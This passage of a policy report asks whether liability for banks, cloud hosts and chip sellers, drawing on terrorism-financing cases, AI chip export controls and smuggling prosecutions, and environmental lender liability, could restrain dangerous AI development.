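Relatives of people the AUC killed sued Chiquita for damages. In June 2024 a federal jury in Florida found the company liable in eight of nine test cases (National Security Archive, 2024) and awarded $38.3 million. At the appeal hearing in January 2026, two judges asked whether the jurors had received the wrong rules on causation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026). The law firm Freshfields thought a reversal was entirely possible (*The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict*, 2026).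 Hundreds of other plaintiffs have similar claims, so Chiquita could end up paying much more than the jury awarded.

### Lafarge's cement plant in Syria

Lafarge, a French cement maker, spent about $680 million building a plant in northern Syria. During the civil war it paid the terrorist groups ISIS and al-Nusrah to let lorries and workers through checkpoints, and bought raw materials from ISIS-controlled suppliers. It later agreed to pay ISIS for each ton of cement it sold, expecting ISIS to block or tax cheaper Turkish cement in return. The Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support* puts the payments at $5.92 million between August 2013 and October 2014, and the plant's sales in roughly that period at $70.3 million.

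Lafarge's executives knew what they were doing. They had intermediaries submit false invoices, used personal email accounts and tried to keep the company's name out of the documents. They also backdated a contract to make it look as if an intermediary had stopped work soon after a United Nations resolution against dealing with ISIS.

In 2022 Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to provide material support and agreed to pay $777.78 million. No company had faced that charge before, although section 2339B was 26 years old. By then Lafarge belonged to the Swiss group Holcim, which had not examined the Syrian business before or after acquiring Lafarge. Some of the cost therefore fell on investors who had never profited from the Syrian plant.

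In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight individuals of financing terrorism. It sentenced Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, to six years in prison, to begin at once (*Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge*, 2026). It fined the company €1.125 million, the maximum for the offence. The court also added a customs fine of €4.57 million (Global Cement, 2026) and ordered the confiscation of €30 million of the company's assets (Al Jazeera, *French court rules cement giant Lafarge guilty of funding Syrian terrorism*, 2026). Lafarge and all eight individuals have appealed.

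### Two banks

Chiquita and Lafarge paid armed groups so they could keep selling bananas and cement. Arab Bank and BNP Paribas sold financial services, so they are more like firms that lend to an AI developer or host its work.

In 2004, American victims of attacks during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000 sued Arab Bank, a Jordanian bank, under a federal law that allows triple damages. They alleged that the bank kept accounts for leaders of Hamas, a designated terrorist group, and for charities Hamas controlled, and that it passed on payments of about $5,300 each from a Saudi fund to the families of dead attackers. The bank replied that it had checked names against official lists and that neither the fund nor the charities were on them. It refused to hand over many customer records, citing bank-secrecy laws, so the judge allowed the jury to infer that it had knowingly served terrorists.

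In 2014 a jury found Arab Bank liable for 24 attacks. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 2018 because the trial judge had told jurors that violating section 2339B was automatically an act of international terrorism. The jury should have decided whether the bank's services met the separate definition of terrorism, which requires a violent or dangerous act. The parties had already settled, so no retrial was needed. A prosecutor can therefore rely on a group's place on the terrorist list alone, but a victim who wants damages has to prove more, including the culpable link to the attack that *Taamneh* requires in aiding-and-abetting claims.

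BNP Paribas, a French bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating American sanctions by moving more than $8.8 billion for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers. Sudan's government was under embargo, partly because of its role in terrorism. The bank hid its Sudanese business by routing payments through smaller banks. According to the Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, a senior compliance officer warned colleagues in 2005 that this evaded the embargo, and another warning followed in 2007. The bank agreed to pay $8.97 billion, parted with 13 employees and lost some of its dollar-clearing business for a year.

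Three Sudanese refugees later sued BNP Paribas for helping their government persecute them, and in October 2025 a New York jury awarded them nearly $21 million in total. It was the first trial among thousands of claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026). The jury had to apply Swiss law, which in the bank's view allowed the transactions. The bank points out in *Sudan Litigation* (2025) that the Swiss and American governments have filed briefs on its side, and that in 2014 the Department of Justice did not consider Sudanese civilians victims of the sanctions offence. Four American banking associations also asked to support the appeal, so the industry evidently takes the verdict seriously. At the end of August 2026, BNP Paribas (2026) said it would soon reply to the refugees' brief.

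### Penalty, gain and delay

The penalties have varied enormously in relation to what the companies gained.

| Case | Penalty or award | What the company gained | Years from end of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiquita, guilty plea | $25 million | Up to $49.4 million in profit | 3 |
| Chiquita, civil verdict | $38.3 million, under appeal at the January 2026 hearing | The same profits | 20 |
| Lafarge, American plea | $777.78 million | $70.3 million in sales | 8 |
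| Lafarge, French conviction | €5.7 million in fines and €30 million confiscated, under appeal | The same sales | 11 |
| Arab Bank, civil verdict | Settlement after an overturned verdict | Banking fees | 10 |
| BNP Paribas, guilty plea | $8.97 billion | Fees on $8.8 billion of transfers | 2 |
| BNP Paribas, civil verdict | Nearly $21 million, under appeal | Banking fees | 14 |

A company that cares only about money will obey the law only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it is greater than the gain from breaking the law. Chiquita's fine was about half its profits, so paying the AUC would have been worthwhile even if punishment had been certain. The maximum fine would have made the payments unprofitable only if the chance of punishment was above 50%. Lafarge's American penalty was eleven times its sales, which would be enough to deter a company that saw a 9% chance of paying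 it. If BNP Paribas earned fees of 1% on its transfers, a chance of about 1% of paying its penalty would have been enough to deter it.

This calculation leaves out Lafarge's plant. If leaving Syria meant writing off the plant's full $680 million cost as well as the sales, the company would have lost $750 million by obeying the law, and the expected penalty would have outweighed that only if the chance of being penalized was at least 96%. The plant was surely worth less than its cost by 2013, but a company with a large fixed investment may have strong reasons to stay.

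Delay weakens penalties. A company that discounts future costs at 8% a year would treat a $38.3 million award 20 years away as about $8.2 million today, and the managers who made the decision may have retired by then. At Chiquita and BNP Paribas, lawyers and compliance staff understood the law correctly, but managers overruled or ignored them. Disregarding that advice was less reckless for the managers than for the company, which would pay any fine years later. Lafont's prison sentence is more likely to worry other chief executives than the €1.125 million fine, which is small for a cement group.

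### Did companies withdraw?

Chiquita's record is the most detailed evidence on whether designation alone makes a company stop paying a terrorist group. Chiquita paid the AUC roughly $875,000 before the designation, or less than $20,000 a month, and over $825,000 in the 29 months after it, or about $28,000 a month. Even after its lawyers told it plainly that the payments were a crime, the company took almost a year to stop. Still, fear of prosecution probably explains why the board reported the payments, which ended ten months later.

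Chiquita had also paid two left-wing groups, the FARC and the ELN, for about eight years. The United States designated both in October 1997, and prosecutors found no evidence of payments to them afterwards. The designations may have deterred Chiquita, but it may instead have stopped paying the FARC because the group could no longer threaten it. The AUC drove the FARC out of Urabá, one of the regions where Chiquita grew bananas, that same year.

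In 2007 a Justice Department official said that Chiquita's plea had put companies "on notice" about protection payments. Lafarge began paying ISIS six years later. Its case does not prove that the warning failed elsewhere, since a company that refused to pay would not appear in court records. Other multinationals left Syria in 2012, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French cement maker convicted of financing terror groups* (2026). But the country was at war and under sanctions, so they had several reasons to leave besides terrorism law.

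Banks seem to have changed more. When BNP Paribas pleaded guilty, the Manhattan district attorney, Cyrus Vance, said that his office's seven big sanctions cases since 2009 had produced "a fundamental change in the way all banks conduct their business". But a prosecutor has an interest in saying so, and BNP Paribas kept handling Iranian business until 2012, nearly two years after promising to cooperate. Banks' closure of charities' accounts is better evidence that they withdrew, although many of those charities had done nothing wrong.

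Prosecution figures do not show whether these cases have deterred companies. Federal prosecutors have charged hundreds of individuals with material support, mostly would-be fighters, recruiters and small donors, but Lafarge was the first company charged. Companies may rarely commit the crime, or prosecutors may rarely pursue them for it. Chiquita's case partly supports the second explanation, because prosecutors charged the company with a different offence even though it had admitted paying a designated group.

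### Did violence fall?

A company can stop paying a group without making the group any less violent. The AUC disbanded between 2003 and 2006 under an agreement with the Colombian government, so its end cannot be credited to Chiquita. Castaño said in 2000 that about 70% of the AUC's money came from drug trafficking. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, a research group in London, estimated that ISIS took in up to $1.9 billion in 2014. Lafarge's payments over more than a year were about 0.3% of that.

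Some statistical studies find fewer attacks after a group is designated a terrorist organization, though not for every group. *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation, International Cooperation, and Terrorism* (Phillips, 2019) found a decline among groups operating in countries allied with the United States. *Can Blacklisting Reduce Terrorist Attacks?* (Jo, Phillips and Alley, 2020) found that groups relying on private funding were the most affected, as one would expect if designation scares off donors and banks. But designation also brings asset freezes, travel bans and closer police cooperation, and governments tend to list groups they are already fighting in other ways. These studies therefore cannot isolate the effect of prosecuting suppliers.

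Terrorist attacks are also cheap. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the September 11, 2001 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000, so a group could lose almost all its suppliers and still afford an attack that kills many people.

### How an AI developer's suppliers differ

The hypothetical start-up needs more than $1 billion, most of it from one bank, and cannot raise that sum from small donors or smuggling. If the bank and the host refused to deal with it, that would probably do far more to stop the project than Chiquita's withdrawal did to stop the AUC. Supplier liability may therefore be more effective against very expensive training runs than it has been against terrorism, provided that the suppliers refuse.

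A supplier can largely comply with section 2339B by checking its customers' names against a published list, because the government has already decided which groups are dangerous. Nobody publishes a list of dangerous AI projects. Export-control lists name some companies that need a licence to buy American chips, but mostly for military and foreign-policy reasons. Unless a government drew up a list for AI, an AI start-up's bank would have to judge the danger for itself, and even if it knew the work was risky, it would rarely know that the start-up was doing anything wrongful.

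A list would also be easier to evade than it looks. Chiquita paid through security firms that were legal in Colombia, and BNP Paribas used smaller banks to disguise Sudanese customers. Arab Bank argued that the charities it served were not listed. A listed AI developer could rent machines through a new company, and a host that checked only the customer's name would miss the connection.

Roberts's argument about freed resources applies well to compute. If a host lets the start-up run a harmless chatbot on rented machines, the start-up can use its own chips for the dangerous training run. A ban modelled on section 2339B would therefore have to cover all hosting for a listed developer, including hosting for harmless products. Outsiders lose little when such a ban applies to a terrorist group, although some groups run clinics and schools. An AI developer might have millions of lawful users who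 would lose the service.

Hosts also face different consequences for refusal than Chiquita and Lafarge did. Nobody is likely to threaten a host's staff for switching off a customer's machines. If the host can rent the same machines to someone else the next day, it loses very little, so even a modest penalty might persuade it to refuse. But a host that has built a data centre for a single developer would be much closer to Lafarge's position, because it could save its huge investment only by continuing to deal with a dangerous partner.

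## Have export controls stopped chip sellers and clouds from helping?

Export controls prohibit sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. They already cover chips, the most important thing an AI developer buys, so they are a closer test than terrorism law of whether liability changes what AI suppliers do. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

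An unlicensed export is itself illegal, so the government can pursue a seller, lender or host without showing that any model did harm. But the controls depend mostly on who the buyer is and where the chips go, so they don't limit how many chips an American start-up with reckless plans can buy.

### When helping is itself a violation

The export regulations forbid aiding and abetting a violation, but they also treat many kinds of help as violations in themselves. General Prohibition 10, the broadest of these rules, forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, transport or otherwise service an exported item if they know that someone has broken the export rules with it or is about to. A bank that lends money to buy chips it knows are smuggled breaks this rule itself. The government doesn't have to prove that the bank wanted the smuggling to succeed or that the loan was substantial assistance, as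 a victim suing the bank for aiding and abetting would.

The prohibition continues after the export. Suppose the start-up's overseas subsidiary pledges its chips as security for the loan, and the bank then learns that a reseller shipped them there illegally. If the start-up defaults, the bank cannot sell the chips without BIS's permission, because the sale would be another violation.

The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. In the patent case about deep fryers, the Supreme Court required deliberate steps to avoid the truth, but an exporter can have knowledge simply by ignoring what is already in its files. A reseller that thinks its buyer will very likely send the servers on to China also has knowledge.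 Awareness of a 1% chance of disaster would not count, because 1% is far short of a high probability.

A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar a company from dealing in American exports.

A separate rule bars "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States) from giving "support" to certain foreign military-intelligence bodies, or to work on weapons of mass destruction, without a licence. Support includes financing, and any contract or service that the person knows may assist these bodies or this work. It can be illegal even if no American goods are involved, so an American engineer employed by a foreign cloud host could break the rule by keeping servers running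 for such users.

### Training for Chinese customers

In May 2025 BIS (2025) explained how these rules apply to chips used to train AI models. A licence may be necessary for three kinds of activity if the person involved knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction:

- Selling advanced chips to a foreign host, knowing that it will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
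- Turning chips that a foreign host already has over to such training.
- Giving support as a US person, or performing any contract or service, that may assist such training.

BIS added that sellers may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. It also warned that it could add foreign companies that train such models to the Entity List, even if they have broken no export rule. Foreign parties on that list need a licence to receive American goods.

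The condition about military use makes the statement much narrower than it looks. Suppose the start-up was based in Beijing and rented compute in Malaysia. The host could see the size of the training run but not the model's purpose, so unless the customer was a known military body, the host would rarely be aware of a high probability that the model was for weapons or spying. If the start-up was building a commercial system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the statement would not stop anyone from helping.

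### What BIS asked of banks

BIS had addressed lenders and payment firms in October 2024, mainly with smuggling to Russia in mind. It reminded banks that General Prohibition 10 covers financing and recommended that they check customers against its lists of restricted parties when opening an account and regularly afterwards. It generally expected them to check a payment before it went through only if it crossed borders and might involve one of a short list of especially sensitive names. Banks were to review other payments afterwards for warning signs, such as a customer that will not identify the final user of the goods, or a payment rerouted at the last minute through another country. A bank that could not explain the warning signs was to hold off on further business with the parties involved.

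Under this arrangement, a bank has to do little about the first suspicious payment and much more about the next one. This puts little burden on lawful customers, but a smuggler can open a new company before the bank finishes its review. The chip smugglers in the cases so far have mostly used new or obscure firms, so checking names would seldom have caught them.

### The smuggling cases

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide the contents and recipients. More than $50 million came by wire transfer from China. At $25,000 a chip, a rough price for an H100, $160 million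 would buy about 6,400 chips.

Prosecutors charged two more men in that investigation. They allege that workers for Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced the Nvidia labels on chips in American warehouses with labels for a fake company, "SANDKYAN". They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Chinese technology company, of helping to arrange inspections of the relabelled chips and of discussing a false story to get detained goods released.

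In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people in a case based in Florida and Alabama. The indictment alleges that they bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never dealt in property, and sent the chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The chips allegedly came from an Alabama electronics firm run by one of the defendants. Two shipments carried 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Investigators stopped two more shipments, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and 50 H200 chips. The defendants allegedly received about $3.9 million from China.

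The largest case concerns people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California maker of AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its Taiwanese sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Fox News reported that $510 million of those servers were allegedly diverted within a few weeks of 2025. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The indictment describes him as a "fixer" who helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 to make a Commerce Department officer inspecting a warehouse think the real ones were still there (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when the Department of Justice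 announced the indictment in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

| Case | Value of the goods | Route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, Texas | At least $160 million | False shipping papers, to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Florida and Alabama | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
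| People linked to Supermicro | About $2.5 billion | Intermediaries, with dummy servers for inspectors | Three people charged, March 2026; one guilty plea, October 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars | Thailand | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| California chief executive | $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested, October 2026 |

The entry for Zheng, Kelly and English is based on MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026), and the last entry is based on Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). Defendants who have not pleaded guilty are presumed innocent.

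Neither Nvidia nor any bank is a defendant in these cases. Supermicro points out that the indictment does not name it as a defendant, and it has cut ties with all three accused. But a company can be held criminally liable for its employees' crimes, so the charges against a board member and a sales manager raise the question of whether Supermicro is liable too. So far prosecutors have treated it as the place where the scheme happened rather than as a participant, although it sold the servers.

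### Penalties and profits

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for February 2026, and Gong would face the same maximum if convicted. Yuan and the California executive could get up to 20 years. Judges usually give much less than the maximum, especially after a guilty plea, but prison can deter even a smuggler with no money.

The financial penalties look weaker. The largest possible fine for Hao Global was twice its gross gain. If it made a tenth of the value of the goods, it gained $16 million and could be fined at most $32 million. Chiquita's largest possible fine was also twice its gain. A fine of that size could deter only a company that expected at least an even chance of paying it.

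Seizures can cost a smuggler more than it earns. An exporter earning a tenth of the sale price loses nine times its profit on a sale when customs officers seize a shipment it has paid for, so it only breaks even if they seize one shipment in ten. The investigators who caught Hsu seized more than $50 million of chips and cash. But if the Chinese buyer has paid in advance, the buyer may bear the loss, and may accept it if it badly needs the chips.

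A civil penalty would be a far stronger deterrent to a large manufacturer. If the maker of $2.5 billion of diverted servers earned a gross margin of 10%, it made $250 million. A penalty of twice the value of the goods would be $5 billion, so the expected penalty would exceed that gain if the chance of paying it was above 5%. For Hao Global, twice the value of the goods would be $320 million, which a small Houston company could not pay. The maximum civil penalty would therefore mainly deter companies that BIS has not yet accused in these chip cases.

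Large technology companies have paid penalties for other exports. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling about $45 million of products to a Chinese military university and its fronts, and agreed to pay more than $140 million. Seagate, which makes hard drives, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, a Chinese company on the Entity List. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei when the rule changed, and Seagate took over their business. The rule therefore changed the conduct of two of the three manufacturers before anyone had paid a penalty under it.

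### How many chips got through

Nobody has a reliable count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there during 2024, with a median of 140,000. At $25,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $3.5 billion. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025, after the US government tightened the controls again.

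The three cases with large stated values total just under $3 billion over more than two years. Even if every allegation is true, they account for less than a year of smuggling at the median estimate, and part of that sum paid for the servers around the chips. The indictment of the people linked to Supermicro makes the lowest estimate hard to believe, since that group alone would probably have moved more than 10,000 chips in a year.

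These numbers do not show that the controls failed. Nvidia lawfully sold about $17 billion of products to China in the year to January 2025, including chips it had weakened to comply with the controls. Without them, Chinese companies would presumably have bought the best chips openly and in much larger quantities. But an AI developer with a few billion dollars and a tolerant supplier could evidently still get enough of the best chips for a serious training run.

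### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said that the company had complied with the law and that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of smuggling.

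The senators were mostly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. McGuire (2026) gives its history in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing partly on the New York Times. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because on paper it was a Singapore company.

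Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Huang told the senators that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips and could not be held accountable for whom his customers sold to.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he made the narrower claim that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so. The test in the regulations is whether the company was aware of a high probability of diversion, and a company can avoid forming a belief even when its files contain strong evidence of diversion. His claim is also limited to customers, so it does not cover a sale to an intermediary that Nvidia expected to supply Megaspeed.

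Mexico lost its suit against gun makers largely because it could not name the crooked dealers. Here the dealer is known to be Megaspeed, and Nvidia seems to have worried enough about it to stop selling to it. An investigator would still have to show that Nvidia knew which of its customers were supplying Megaspeed and knew of a violation that those sales would advance. Senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's directors (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lawmakers are also examining Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which could bear on what the company knew. He denies giving her confidential information.

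Huang testified that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect diverted chips. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. McGuire sees "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and evidence that governments should not leave enforcement to private companies. Nvidia took its most visible steps amid a scandal and two congressional inquiries, so political pressure probably influenced them more than the prosecution of people like Hsu did.

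### The cloud gap

Megaspeed could serve Chinese developers without sending any chips to China. For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not exporting the computers, because the machines stayed where they were. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy 10,000 advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia, as long as nobody involved knew of a forbidden military use. Some of the lenders and suppliers behind such data centres may have broken no rule, even if they knew who the customer was.

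The Remote Access Security Act was meant to close this gap by letting the Commerce Department control remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The administration then acted under its existing powers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows the centre will provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country. A foreign data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence to start serving such customers. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

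Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, which is low given that the largest clusters have tens of thousands. BIS counts the machines in linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a large run among several buildings. Recommendation software for shops and social media is exempt.

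The new rule applies without proof of a military purpose. It gives suppliers a simple test they can apply before accepting a customer, which is what Kraakman's bouncers need. A Malaysian host can usually find out where its customer's parent company has its headquarters, but it could seldom learn what a model was for. General Prohibition 10 also applies to violations of this rule, so a bank that knows a data centre is serving a Chinese developer without a licence can no longer safely finance the data centre's chips.

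BIS made a similar change for chip factories. They must presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they can rebut that presumption, and the new rule removes some ways of rebutting it when the chip's designer has links to countries of concern. So a factory owner gains nothing by staying ignorant about a customer.

BIS (2026) disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said he had never seen such a rule written by anyone but BIS. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also contains contestable claims about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. If BIS acted on those claims, hosts that had relied on its former position could face penalties for conduct they reasonably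 thought lawful. That might make them much more cautious, but it would be unfair and would lead other suppliers to distrust official guidance.

Some gaps remain. The new rule depends on an export or a change of use abroad, so a host renting machines in Virginia to a Chinese developer appears to fall outside it. A law on remote access could cover that host. Chinese-owned companies in the United States can also buy chips without a licence. A CBS News investigation found that some of them had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

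### Tracking the chips

The Chip Security Act would instead make exported chips easier to trace. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, it would oblige the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to be covered by a security mechanism that can reliably reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be software that checks a chip's location, or periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator can prepare for a periodic inspection. The Supermicro-linked case supports this objection, since the alleged conspirators expected the inspector and had time to set up dummy servers.

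In November, negotiators were discussing the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They expected to publish the final text in December. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

Location checks would matter for liability as well as for enforcing export controls. If a check showed that a chip Nvidia had sold for use in Singapore was in Shanghai, Nvidia would have specific knowledge about one shipment and one buyer. It could hardly keep supplying that buyer and claim that it had only general worries about smuggling.

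### Makers, resellers and banks

The controls changed how the large chip designers handled the first sale of their chips. Nvidia stopped selling its best chips directly to China and designed weaker ones that met the rules. When the government restricted one of those too, in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That October, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

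Export controls had much less effect after the first sale. A designer earns the same from a chip whether the buyer uses it in Singapore or sends it to Shenzhen, and until recently it could treat a distributor's customers as the distributor's responsibility. Smuggling moved to small intermediaries in Texas, Florida, Singapore and Malaysia, which could place orders, take a margin and disappear. Such companies can pay almost none of a large penalty. Megaspeed, an intermediary with hardly any money of its own, placed orders worth billions, and only the makers, lenders and larger resellers were in a position to question them.

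BIS conceded that the intermediaries had moved to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil when it introduced a licence requirement for chips sent there. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the seller reports the sales. The trade may move again, and BIS has reserved the power to add countries and to penalise governments that tolerate evasion. Each added country makes smuggling slower and more expensive, but also makes lawful buyers there wait for licences.

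US policy on which chip sales are allowed has also become less stable. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to send certain chips to China, including the H200, with case-by-case review. Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H200s three months earlier. Selling them to China without a licence is still a crime, but a reseller may find it harder to see a sale as seriously wrong when the government might approve the same sale for someone else.

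There is little sign that banks changed their conduct over AI chips. Hsu's payments and the smaller ones in the Florida case went through the banking system, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars within about two years of having almost nothing. Prosecutors have not alleged that any bank knew of the smuggling, and lending to a company that rented computers to Alibaba was not obviously illegal before November 2026. Banks did respond to the campaign over Russia, in which officials told them which goods to look for and which routes smugglers used. In about a year from June 2022, they reported roughly $1 billion of suspicious transactions connected with evading the export controls.

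## What happens when lenders answer for their borrowers' harm?

The banks that financed the chip trade had little reason to ask where the chips were going, because they lost nothing when a shipment was diverted. In the early 1990s, by contrast, banks that lent on polluted land in Alabama, Florida and Georgia could owe the whole cost of cleaning it up. A federal court had ruled that a lender could be liable if it merely had the power to influence how the borrower handled its waste. Congress ended that rule in 1996, and economists have since used the change to measure the effects of lender liability.

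### A print works in Georgia

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or Superfund) makes certain people pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. They include a site's current owner and operator, and whoever owned or operated it when the waste was dumped. Liability is strict and unlimited, and a party that contributed very little can owe the entire bill. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) puts the average cost of a clean-up in 1995 at $25–30 million.

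CERCLA can hold a lender liable as an owner or operator, so the government does not have to prove that the lender knew about the pollution. In some states, including Georgia, a lender can take legal title to land as security for a loan, which makes it look like an owner. The Act therefore exempted lenders that held title mainly to protect a loan and did not participate in managing the site, but it did not define participation.

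The dispute that tested the exemption began at a textile printing works in Swainsboro, Georgia. *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (U.S. District Court, S.D. Georgia, 1993) sets out the facts. Fleet, a finance company, advanced money against the works' unpaid customer invoices and took its land and equipment as security. The works entered bankruptcy in 1979 and closed in 1981. Fleet then hired one contractor to auction the equipment and let another remove what was left. In 1984, Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspectors found several hundred drums of hazardous chemicals there, along with asbestos debris. The EPA cleaned up the site and sued Fleet for the cost.

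In 1990 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, sent the case to trial. It held that a lender could be liable if it was involved deeply enough in a borrower's finances to have a "capacity to influence" the treatment of waste, even if it had never used that capacity. The judges expected lenders to respond by investigating borrowers' waste practices and writing the risk into their loans. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, disagreed the same year and held that a lender could be liable only if it had taken some actual part in managing the site.

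Fleet lost at trial, but for a narrower reason. The judge applied a more lenient rule that the EPA had since issued. Fleet had paid the remaining workers' wages and approved every shipment and price after the works closed, and the judge thought any sensible lender would have done the same. He held Fleet liable for how its contractors handled the hazardous materials while clearing the building. The 1990 standard mattered more to lenders that had never touched a polluted site.

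Lenders seem to have reacted strongly to clean-up liability. Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reports a preliminary survey by the American Bankers Association in which 63% of 7,041 lenders said they had rejected loan applications for fear of it. More than 275 had abandoned property held as security instead of taking it over. The association was lobbying for protection at the time, and its 63% figure counts lenders that had ever refused a loan for this reason, so it does not measure how many borrowers went without loans. Environmental groups thought the banks were exaggerating their exposure, according to the Chicago Fed's *Lender Liability Under Environmental Law* (1991).

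The D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's rule in 1994 because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable. Congress restored much the same protection by statute two years later, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Congress Provides Relief to Lenders and Fiduciaries From Environmental Cleanup Liability* (1996). Under the 1996 Act, an unused power to influence a borrower does not count as participating in management. A lender becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would. It may inspect the site, renegotiate the loan, and require the borrower to comply with environmental law and deal with a leak without becoming liable.

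A similar law for AI would let the hypothetical start-up's bank demand the $20 million safety programme, send in inspectors and withhold the next instalment without becoming liable. Lenders would avoid the difficulty Microsoft faces in the Adams case, where the claim against it is based on its alleged say over a release. But the bank would have much less reason to use those powers.

As with the abandoned properties, a bank that feared liability might also refuse to take over a failed developer's data centre, which might leave the dangerous model stored there unguarded.

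### Why more liability can mean less care

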